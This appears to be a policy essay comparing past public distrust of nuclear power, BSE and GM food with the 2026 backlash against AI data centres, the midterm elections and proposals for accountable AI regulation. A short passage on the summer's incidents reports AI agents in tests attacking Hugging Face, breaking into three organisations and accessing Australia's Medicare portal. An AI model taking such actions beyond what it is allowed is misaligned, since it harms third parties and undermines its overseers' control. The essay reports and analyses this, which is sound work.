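Utilities nevertheless ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many were much larger than any in operation. The AEC's experts realised that in the worst case a melting core could break through the building around it, so safety would depend on the emergency cooling system. In tests on a nine-inch model core in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the results were far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to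 keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee while it quickly wrote new safety rules.

News of the tests got out, and even friendly observers criticised how the AEC had handled them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, called the new rules vague, and its criticism received wide publicity. By the early 1970s, newspapers that had once reported the promise of nuclear power were reporting a dispute over whether its safety systems worked.

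Opponents now used the hearings that Congress had made mandatory in 1957. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes how the Union of Concerned Scientists joined the licensing hearing for the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that opponents mounted a major challenge at one hearing in 1966 and at nine in 1970. A federal appeals court then required the AEC to study the environmental effects of every licensing decision, which added about two years to pending cases.

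States had less power to act. The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2011) explains that federal law bars them from regulating nuclear plants on grounds of radiation safety. California got around this in 1976 by passing a law that blocked new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that California's reasons were economic.

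Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, under pressure from critics who wanted stricter safety rules and supporters who wanted faster licences. It gave the job of promoting nuclear power to a new energy agency and responsibility for safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It abolished the Joint Committee three years later.

Creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not restore confidence. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the reactor open within two days alarmed people around the world, although Kasperson and colleagues thought the released radiation was unlikely to kill anyone. A presidential commission later found that some key NRC offices still held "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy".

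### Costs, demand and distrust

American utilities ordered no reactors for decades after 1978, and they eventually cancelled more than 100 earlier orders, including every one placed from 1974 onwards. Orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot explain why they stopped.

Slower growth in demand is a better explanation. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in a decade. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to roughly 3 per cent or less, so doubling would take at least 23 years. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered, and they cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones. Construction costs were also rising quickly, and high interest rates made ten-year projects very expensive. Many voters still supported nuclear power. In June 1976, Californians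 voted about two to one against a ballot measure to restrict it.

Distrust contributed to the cost of nuclear plants, because contested hearings and new safety requirements delayed construction. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor received its operating licence six years after its construction permit. The second reactor, permitted in 1974, took 13 years, which included the period of stricter regulation after the Three Mile Island accident.

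But opponents caused only part of the delay. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew about sixfold, while its regulatory staff grew by only half. The larger reactor designs also raised new safety questions. The size of the delay is uncertain. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970, while Walker puts it at about a year in 1965 and just over 18 months in 1970.

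Slower growth in electricity demand and rising costs therefore probably did more than distrust to end new reactor orders. Distrust made the remaining projects slower and more expensive. It also explains the end of the Atomic Energy Commission much better than electricity demand does, because cancelled plants alone would not have given Congress a reason to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power.

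The United States later partly reversed its move toward stricter nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, but after years of complaints from utilities, Congress pressed it in the 1990s to be more flexible. Longstreth and colleagues describe public support for nuclear power as broad today. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to mention the benefits of nuclear energy in its mission statement, 50 years after deciding that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear energy.

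### Germany's two nuclear exits

Germans had distrusted nuclear power for decades before the Fukushima accident in Japan. In 1975, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, and the utility never built it. The Green party grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement and entered the national parliament in 1983. The Social Democrats also turned against nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and they formed a government with the Greens in 1998. That government's 2002 law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s.

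In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. Three days later, Merkel suspended the extension, and the authorities soon shut down the oldest reactors. On 27 March, her party lost control of the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for nearly six decades, and a Green went on to lead the state. On 30 June, the national parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

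Germany's reactors had not changed in the first three days after the Fukushima accident. In Kasperson's terms, the accident had high signal value because it happened in a rich, technically advanced country. If Japan could lose control of a reactor, it was harder to believe assurances that Germany could not.

IPS Journal attributes Germany's nuclear shutdown to public opposition after Fukushima, but that can be only part of the explanation, because France and Britain kept nuclear power after the same accident. Germany also had a strong anti-nuclear party, an important state election within weeks and an earlier exit law to return to. The 2011 decision largely restored the old timetable, so the unstable policy was the extension of reactor lifetimes, which had lasted less than six months.

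In 2013, a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the emergency order shutting the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not heard from its operator first. In 2021, the national government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

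### BSE and genetically modified food

Distrust can also move from one technology to another. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, British ministers repeatedly said that beef was safe to eat despite an epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. In 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger on camera. In March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected humans.

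An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake and left the public feeling betrayed. Much like the AEC, the agriculture ministry had a double role, responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. Britain set up a separate Food Standards Agency in 2000.

Large shipments of genetically modified (GM) soya from the United States began reaching Europe a few months after the announcement about BSE. According to IPS Journal, the public had great confidence in biotechnology in the early 1990s, but by the end of the decade European countries were considering bans on GM organisms. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

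BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it gave people a reason to doubt officials who said a new food was safe. Opposition to GM food also had other causes. In Austria, more than 1.2 million people signed a petition against GM technology in 1997, four years before the country found its first case of BSE. In Britain, shoppers kept buying a clearly labelled GM tomato paste for some time after March 1996. They may have objected less to GM food when they could choose whether to buy it, which they could not do with GM soya that suppliers had mixed into ordinary products.

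### Distrusted technologies that kept spreading

American farmers now plant GM varieties on more than nine-tenths of their maize and soya land, although public confidence in GM food has fallen. IPS Journal reports that the share of Americans who thought GM food was safe fell to 37 per cent in 2014 and 27 per cent in 2020, even though about 88 per cent of scientists in one survey thought so. Farmers chose the seeds, while most shoppers did not know which products contained GM ingredients. In Europe, opponents could work through national governments, which had the power to hold up approvals. Even so, European farmers continued to import large amounts of GM soya to feed their animals.

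Social media also spread while its reputation got worse. *Artificial Debates* cites surveys in which the share of Americans who thought digital technology made the world better fell from 65 per cent in 2000 to 51 per cent in 2013. By 2022, 64 per cent thought social media had been bad for democracy. Most people kept using it, and Congress passed no comprehensive law to regulate it.

Distrust of cars, by contrast, led to lasting rules without turning people against driving. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a common cycle in which people welcome a technology, such as cars or television, and then demand regulation as problems accumulate. Congress passed a major car safety law in 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader had accused manufacturers of selling dangerous vehicles, but Americans continued to buy more cars.

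Nuclear power and GM food are famous examples because public confidence in them collapsed and policy then changed. Cases chosen for this reason can show how lost confidence changes policy, but not how often it does. To estimate that, researchers would have to start with all the technologies that people came to distrust, including those whose politics hardly changed.

Neither example had nearly as many daily users as AI. About half of Americans now use AI, according to *Artificial Debates*. Reactors were sold to utilities, and a household could not tell whether its electricity came from one. People who use a chatbot every day would notice if it disappeared, and some would complain to their representatives. Kasperson and colleagues also thought that direct experience can make a hazard less frightening, as it does for drivers, although it can also make it more frightening.

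Of Baumgartner and Jones's cases, smoking is probably the closest to AI in how many people use it. About four in ten American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, just after the Surgeon General published a report linking cigarettes to lung cancer. The tobacco industry kept much of its political power for decades, until lawsuits, taxes and local smoking bans gradually weakened it. Having many users may therefore slow the collapse of an industry's political power without preventing it. However, nicotine is addictive, which gave smokers a reason to continue that most AI users don't have.

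## What has distrust done to AI politics so far?

Americans' distrust of AI has had its clearest political effect on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The same day, the Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres, won both chambers of Congress. It is much less certain that distrust of AI helped them win, and there is little sign that voters were reacting against government control of AI.

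### Widespread worry, low priority

Many Americans worried about AI in 2026, but few ranked it among the country's most important issues. Navigator Research had found in December 2025 that few people treated it as a top issue. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) placed it 30th of 40 issues, though it was rising faster than any other. The firm used maxdiff, a method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important issues from short lists, so they can't call every issue important, as they could if they rated each one separately.

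By the middle of the year AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, according to an Economist editorial carried by Mint. Ten issues ranked below it, as in the earlier ranking, so its relative position had hardly changed. In the autumn, Gallup ranked AI and data centres 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena University, less than 1 per cent of the electorate called them the most important issue in their vote for Congress. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites both polls as evidence that AI did not define the election.

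Candidates still had good reason to take AI seriously, because an issue that almost no voters put first can decide a close race if it changes a few votes. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter AI guardrails.

### The fight over data centres

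A company can release a model without local permission, but it usually needs that permission to build a data centre. People who distrusted AI could therefore turn to a county board or city council, which could refuse a project regardless of what Congress did. Baumgartner and Jones call such an institution a venue.

Opposition to data centres grew quickly. A poll for Heatmap Pro found that 75 per cent of registered voters opposed a data centre near them in August 2026, up from 42 per cent a year earlier, according to Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a smaller rise over a shorter period, from 49 per cent in a survey ending in March to 61 per cent four months later. Among rural Americans, who live where companies plan most new centres, the share who thought data centres were bad for the environment rose from 32 per cent in January to half by August,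 according to Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026). An ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll described by The Pulse of NH found that by October about two-thirds of adults opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society.

The opponents also organised. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Data Center Watch, a firm that tracks these disputes, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March (*Q1 2026*, 2026). The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Uko's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026) gives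 a much lower figure for the second quarter of 2026, but opposition may not have weakened. Many state legislatures meet early in the year, and Data Center Watch thought their sessions had added to the first-quarter total.

These sums can overstate the effect on construction, since a company may later build a delayed project or move it elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments. The three projects would have used 2.3 gigawatts of power in total, compared with the 38 gigawatts of capacity that companies expected to have running by 2027. This does not contradict Data Center Watch's count, because bans are only one way to delay a project, but it suggests that the opposition had not yet slowed the industry much.

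Politicians changed their positions on data centres faster than the industry changed its plans. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in August 2026 he announced a halt to new data centre permits. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, called for a moratorium until the state passed new legislation, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).

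These politicians' switches look like Granovetter's threshold model, in which each defection makes the next one easier. But they might have switched at about the same time without watching one another, because they could all read the same polls.

### The summer's incidents

Several incidents in the summer gave people new reasons to doubt that AI companies could control their systems. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. An OpenAI agent also accessed Australia's Medicare portal that summer, though this came to light later.

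In Kasperson's terms, incidents like these probably had high signal value, but they cannot have started the opposition to data centres. In early June, 57 per cent of Americans already opposed a data centre in their community (Reuters, 2026), and the record quarter for disrupted projects had ended in March.

The incidents may have done more to raise fears about AI itself. In September, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. In October, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. Without answers to the same questions from the spring, these figures don't show how much the incidents added to those fears.

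### Forty-one ballot measures

The November ballot measures are the clearest evidence that opposition to data centres affected votes, because people could vote on the centres without choosing a party. A Republican who disliked a proposed centre could vote to limit it and still support every Republican candidate.

Many of the measures were milder than a ban. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common type capped a centre's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some measures applied only for a limited period, such as 180 days. A Kansas measure went much further and imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected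 extra reviews for some industrial projects.

Other counts differ slightly because trackers include different measures and dates. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a full-year tally in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured tighter limits.

Campaigners have more reason to seek a vote where they expect to win, and 21 of the 41 November measures were in Ohio, so the results don't establish that almost every American community would vote the same way. The votes were also about land, water and electricity, not about who may train a frontier model or what it may do.

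### What the exit polls show

The Democrats won in places long out of their reach, taking the governorships of Texas and Georgia and a Senate seat in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted by 50 per cent to 45.1 after an advertisement called Husted "the face of data centers", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

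Not every politician who changed position late won. In Texas, Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who said his halt to permits existed "in name only". Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Texas shut down its automatic permit system after the campaign group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits.

In NBC's national exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* applies the combined 56 per cent to AI and data centres together. The difference matters because a voter might fear losing a job to AI but not mind data centres, or oppose a local data centre but like AI.

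The 56 per cent is compatible with the low rankings in other polls because NBC let voters rate several factors as crucial or major. A voter could put prices first and still count data centres as a major factor. Even so, AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

An exit poll can show what voters believed and whom they chose, but not whom they would have chosen if data centres had never become an issue. A lifelong Democrat could truthfully call the issue crucial and still have voted Democratic without it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a local centre backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they mostly voted Republican, so their opposition seldom outweighed party loyalty.

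It is also hard to tell from comparing states whether AI and data centres moved more votes where people cared about them more, because the states differ so little. The issue was a crucial or major factor for 57 per cent of voters in Texas, 55 per cent in Ohio and 53 per cent in Mississippi.

### The record of the super PACs

Two rival networks of super PACs tried to influence the next Congress's AI policy. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

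Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to federal election records reviewed in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). Public First Action, part of the rival camp, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

Published spending totals differ mainly because they cover different groups and periods. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to put the two networks' spending in the primaries at $50.7 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats in the whole election cycle.

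The largest share of the spending went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's AI safety law, lost it by 39 per cent to 35 with most votes counted. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to Sledge's analysis. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* puts the total above $27 million, counting various AI groups.

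Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, but his defeat is weak evidence that the spending worked. The winner, Micah Lasher, had the support of the district's retiring congressman and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Some observers thought the attacks only made Bores better known. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he promised not to take direction from AI companies on either side.

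After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided competitive races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely on safe seats, so its candidates' many wins are weak evidence of its influence. The candidates it backed in riskier races mostly lost. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican who lost in South Carolina, and Leading the Future's Republican arm also backed House candidates who lost in Montana and North Carolina. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported, kept his seat.

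Groups that wanted stricter rules also had mixed results. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, several of whom lost. Guardrails Alliance, which also favours regulation, spent more than $1 million opposing Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, who lost to a candidate the group had supported.

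These results fit a national swing better than a revolt against the AI industry. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost. If voters had mainly wanted to punish candidates friendly to the industry, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than the others. But many voters may not have known who paid for which advertisement. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) notes that the networks' advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI.

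### Bills, jobs and the president

Some survey evidence connects data centres with the Democratic win. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers describe an August poll of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

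That makes it less likely that opposition to data centres was just another sign of being a Democrat. But the poll measured intentions three months before the election. Trump was also the most prominent supporter of data centres, so independents who disliked him may have turned against both the centres and his party. Controlling for party and ideology would not fully rule that out.

Dislike of the president is probably the strongest rival explanation. Trump told voters to "pretend I'm on the ballot", and Popular Information's *Pretend I'm on the ballot* (2026) argues that many did. Several winning Democrats had made corruption in his administration a central issue. Sixty-seven per cent also disapproved of his handling of AI, but that could reflect their general view of him. AI ranked low among voters' concerns, so it is hard to believe that the elections were more of a referendum on AI than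 on Trump, as investment analyst Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute suggested to Reuters.

The parties' reputations on data centres also suggest that AI was not the main cause. When an early September poll by the New York Times and Siena asked likely voters which party they trusted on the issue, 42 per cent chose the Republicans and 40 per cent the Democrats, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). The Democrats may have gained an advantage by November, but they did not have one in early September.

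Electricity bills could explain some votes without any distrust of AI. In June, 77 per cent of Americans worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties. But when researchers in the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, only 10 per cent mentioned utility costs, while 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI and its industry. People may agree that they worry about bills when a pollster suggests it, but otherwise think first of water or noise.

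The fear of higher bills may also be partly mistaken. The Economist thought that AI was probably not yet raising electricity prices or causing lay-offs, though it wanted better statistics. These fears can still change votes, even if the harms have not happened. In October, 65 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

Distrust may also influence these other worries. Someone who distrusts AI companies may be quicker to believe that a data centre will drain the local reservoir, as Siegrist and Cvetkovich's theory suggests. CBS's exit poll fits this idea, since voters who thought AI did more harm than good were also the ones who opposed local centres.

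But distrust of AI cannot explain all of the opposition to data centres. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while opinions about AI's effect on the country stayed the same. A poor opinion of AI may explain why data centres had so many potential opponents, but the rapid rise that spring probably came from the buildings themselves, the campaigns against them and the publicity they received.

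Distrust of AI may have helped some Democrats in close races, but a broad reaction against the president and the cost of living would probably have produced most of the national result without it. Data centres were a major campaign issue in Ohio, but Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warned against attributing the state's Senate result directly to them.

### Did anyone vote against government control?

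The backlash was mostly a demand for more government control. In Annenberg's second survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had called for a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. His supporters may have distrusted the government of the day, but they evidently did not want the state to leave AI alone.

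The published NBC and CBS poll results concern data centres and AI's effects on society, so they cannot show whether the June shutdown of Anthropic's models or any other federal order made any candidate lose votes. Such an effect is possible, but neither the polls nor the spending records contain evidence of it.

Distrust of overseers is easier to see in local politics. Loren Smith, a retired Republican in South Bend, Indiana, told Reuters he was concerned about a lack of transparency from both developers and local officials. Campaigners complained that developers made officials sign agreements to keep projects confidential. In Minnesota, Democratic congressional candidate Matt Little wanted to ban such agreements nationally.

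Some ballot measures took decisions away from officials. A few required voters' approval before construction, and only another public vote can reverse the ten-year ban in Kansas. People who trusted their council would have less reason to demand this. In Scharpf's terms, these voters wanted more input legitimacy. Their votes are the best evidence that distrust of officials changed policy, but those officials handled planning and tax breaks, not access to frontier models.

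### Using AI and voting against it

AI use at work grew in New Hampshire even as residents became more worried about AI. The share of workers who used it at work rose from 44 per cent in October 2025 to 59 per cent in May 2026, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). Over the same months, the share of residents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country rose by three points, to nearly two-thirds. Most of the growth in use was occasional use, as only about one worker in four used AI at work several times a week or more.

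Some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon early in 2026. The protest did not stop the service from growing to about 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. The boycott may still have worked among the people it was aimed at, since new users elsewhere could easily outnumber Americans who cancelled.

Use and disapproval of AI can rise together, perhaps partly because some people think it is good for them but bad for society. In the October ABC poll, half of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, and 57 per cent thought it was bad for society. At least 7 per cent must have believed both (50 + 57 − 100), and the true share could be much larger.

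It is quite reasonable to use AI while supporting limits on it. A student who stops using a chatbot loses its help straight away but hardly affects how companies build AI. If she votes for a limit on data centres and her side wins, the limit applies to everyone. She also risks little personally, since a model running in a centre three states away works just as well. Drivers who support stricter pollution limits make a similar choice.

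Many workers also have less choice about using AI than customers do. An employer may build AI into software that staff have to use, and a worker who dislikes this can vote against a politician more easily than cancel the company's contract. Fewer than half of the people surveyed in New Hampshire reported a positive experience of using AI, so widespread use does not show that people are satisfied with it.

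### How far could the backlash go?

Outside the United States, the politics of AI has sometimes been about who gets the money. In South Korea, Samsung workers threatened to strike in 2026 for special payouts after chip profits soared. They assumed that the AI boom would continue and that they should share in it. A company can settle that complaint by paying workers more, whereas an Ohio town that objects to data centers wants them built elsewhere.

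Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election because AI will begin to affect voters personally. He expects some voters to lose their jobs, and he thinks voters will also turn against the release of dangerous models and government use of AI to watch them.

He bases the timing on research that found the abilities of the best models doubling about every four months. At that rate, models would become 256 times more capable after eight doublings, or 32 months, which roughly matches his estimate of 250 times by the 2028 election. Even if the trend continues, AI won't necessarily disrupt people's lives 250 times as much, because companies take time to adopt new tools and a voter who has kept the same job may hardly notice the improvement.

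The Cato Institute reads the midterms more cautiously. It accepts that AI influenced many voters, particularly in some key races, but thinks the economy mattered far more. It also expects the new Democratic Congress to clash with a White House that prefers light regulation, which would leave much of the activity to the states. This view is compatible with McGuire's prediction, which concerns 2028, but it means the 2026 result is weak support for his claim that AI will become the most important issue.

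The Economist agreed with McGuire that the backlash was only beginning, but warned that governments could overreact by depriving AI of computing power or regulating it into uselessness. It compared this with a backlash during the pandemic that had held back research on mRNA vaccines. It still wanted firm rules against serious dangers such as bioterrorism and cyber-attacks, partly because these rules would weaken the case for indiscriminate bans.

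So far, local limits have delayed little of the planned computing capacity, and many still allow smaller centres. Overreaction would become more likely if national politicians copied the strictest local measures. Senator Bernie Sanders has already cited the ballot results in calling for a national ban on new data centres. Cato opposes a ban because it thinks communities should make these decisions themselves, including whether to reject a project. But a voter who wants Congress to make AI safer may only get to vote on stopping a local data centre.

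## What could make government control of AI more legitimate?

Most Americans want the government to control AI more, but they also doubt that government. Abiri proposes three principles that could make such control easier to accept. Integration means AI rules come from institutions people already accept as lawmakers. Familiarity means people can find the rules, and the reasons for them, in a form they know how to use. Contestation means people have a real chance to have someone impartial reconsider a decision. Abiri is mainly concerned with the power of AI systems and the companies behind them, but a ministry that controls AI can also violate all three principles.

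### From principles to rules

For a government, integration could mean that officials may license, block or recall a model only as allowed by a statute or by a regulation that an agency has openly made under one. The agency would publish its reasons, reopen the regulation on a fixed timetable and answer petitions to change it. Abiri would keep the most demanding procedure for systems that materially affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes. Publication and registration may be enough for other systems.

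Abiri calls one version public constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Under Abiri's proposal, a public body would adopt such a text and explain its reasons, and outsiders could check whether the model follows it. A model with users around the world could follow one basic text plus local additions, because people in one country rarely accept rules that another country wrote for them.

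Familiarity would require a single public rulebook in plain language, always in the same place, with a list of every change and advance notice of the important ones. Even a small company could then check whether its next model would break the rules. American practice in 2026 fell far short of this. In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to end confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. The rules stayed private, which made smaller developers unhappy, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

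The terms in the rulebook should also stay stable. On 29 September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its communications and non-statutory documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban that kind of AI permanently, but a voter could now easily think he wants to ban chatbots.

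People who challenge an agency's decision could have a right to a second decision from someone outside the agency, with written reasons and by a published deadline. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the challenger would not automatically lose. Abiri also proposes guaranteeing reviewers access to the technical material they need and keeping a public register of appeals, including any rules that changed as a result.

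Nobody has tested these three rules on an AI regulator. In the research behind them, people who see a procedure as fair tend to see the authority as legitimate, but it is much less clear which belief causes the other.

### An urgent order that someone can review

An agency facing an immediate threat cannot hold hearings before it acts. In June 2026 Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order against its two models, and a real attack might leave even less time. A workable procedure would let officials act that quickly but require them to justify the order within days.

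The first step would be a statute, passed before any emergency, that names the official who can sign an order, defines the danger that justifies one and lists what the official can demand. American food law offers a model. Since 2011 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to order recalls of dangerous food, but it must first give the company a chance to act voluntarily, and only the agency's head can sign the order. A statute already in place would not delay the response to an emergency. But if legislators define the danger too narrowly, officials may be powerless against a threat that nobody foresaw, and if they define it too broadly, officials will set their own limits.

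The official would then have to give reasons in writing, including the kind of danger, an outline of the evidence and what the company must do before the agency will lift the order. One page could accompany the order, and a fuller statement could follow within 24 hours. Writing the first page might delay the order by an hour or two. The document could also leak, so the details of any flaw should go in a sealed annex for the company and the reviewer.

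The order should expire automatically, perhaps after 14 days. With that limit, the June order would have lapsed four days before Commerce withdrew it. The security risk is that attackers can wait for the deadline, and officials may have to prepare a renewal in the middle of a crisis. Renewal can also become a habit. Under American law, presidents must renew a national emergency every year, and they have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Someone other than the official who issued an AI order should therefore have to approve any extension.

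Independent review can happen quickly. Under British surveillance law, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant without a judge's prior approval, but a senior judge must review it within three working days, and the warrant ends if the judge refuses to approve it. Even an approved warrant lapses after five working days unless it is renewed. The American food law gives a company a hearing within two days of a recall order, though the agency itself holds the hearing.

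For an AI order, the judge would need technical staff with security clearance and the right to see the test results. More people would then know the secret, and engineers would have to answer the judge's questions when they could be fixing the flaw. The judge could also be wrong and release a dangerous model. Regular rehearsals would reduce these problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard an unused and untested power to stop a system as "a claim, not a fact".

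Finally, the agency would publish the sealed material after a set period, such as 90 days, unless the reviewer agreed that part of it was still dangerous. It would also publish how many orders it had issued and what happened to each. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge. Publication has risks even after a delay, since attackers can still learn from old test results, and officials may write less frankly if they know the public will read their reasons.

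The British and American laws show that governments can act first and face review within days, but not that people trust a government more for doing so.

### What the companies signed

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies to control themselves. They agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of each board read the audits and enforce repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal way to enforce any of these commitments.

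On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have its board committee meet by then. These deadlines make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, but not to judge whether the standards are any good.

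The accord does poorly on Abiri's principles. A president and six chief executives agreed to it without Congress. The audits go to the companies' boards, and outsiders gain no right to challenge anything. Strictly, the accord isn't government control, because the state cannot make a company comply.

The choice of auditors is another weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, though her firm sells this kind of assurance and would gain from stricter accreditation. Vinh Nguyen, who does not share that interest, makes a similar point in his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. AI companies have often paid the organisations that evaluate them, and have hired away their staff with better offers. Nguyen wants the companies to fund evaluators through an independent non-profit organisation. He also wants Congress to create a self-regulatory body with legal power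 to certify evaluators and to set and enforce rules.

Voluntary rules can still be a useful start. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among the institutions it covered and only later became law. They found that almost all of the fifty older safeguards they studied began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. But a collection like this can easily miss safeguards that failed early, so it cannot show how often voluntary rules become binding.

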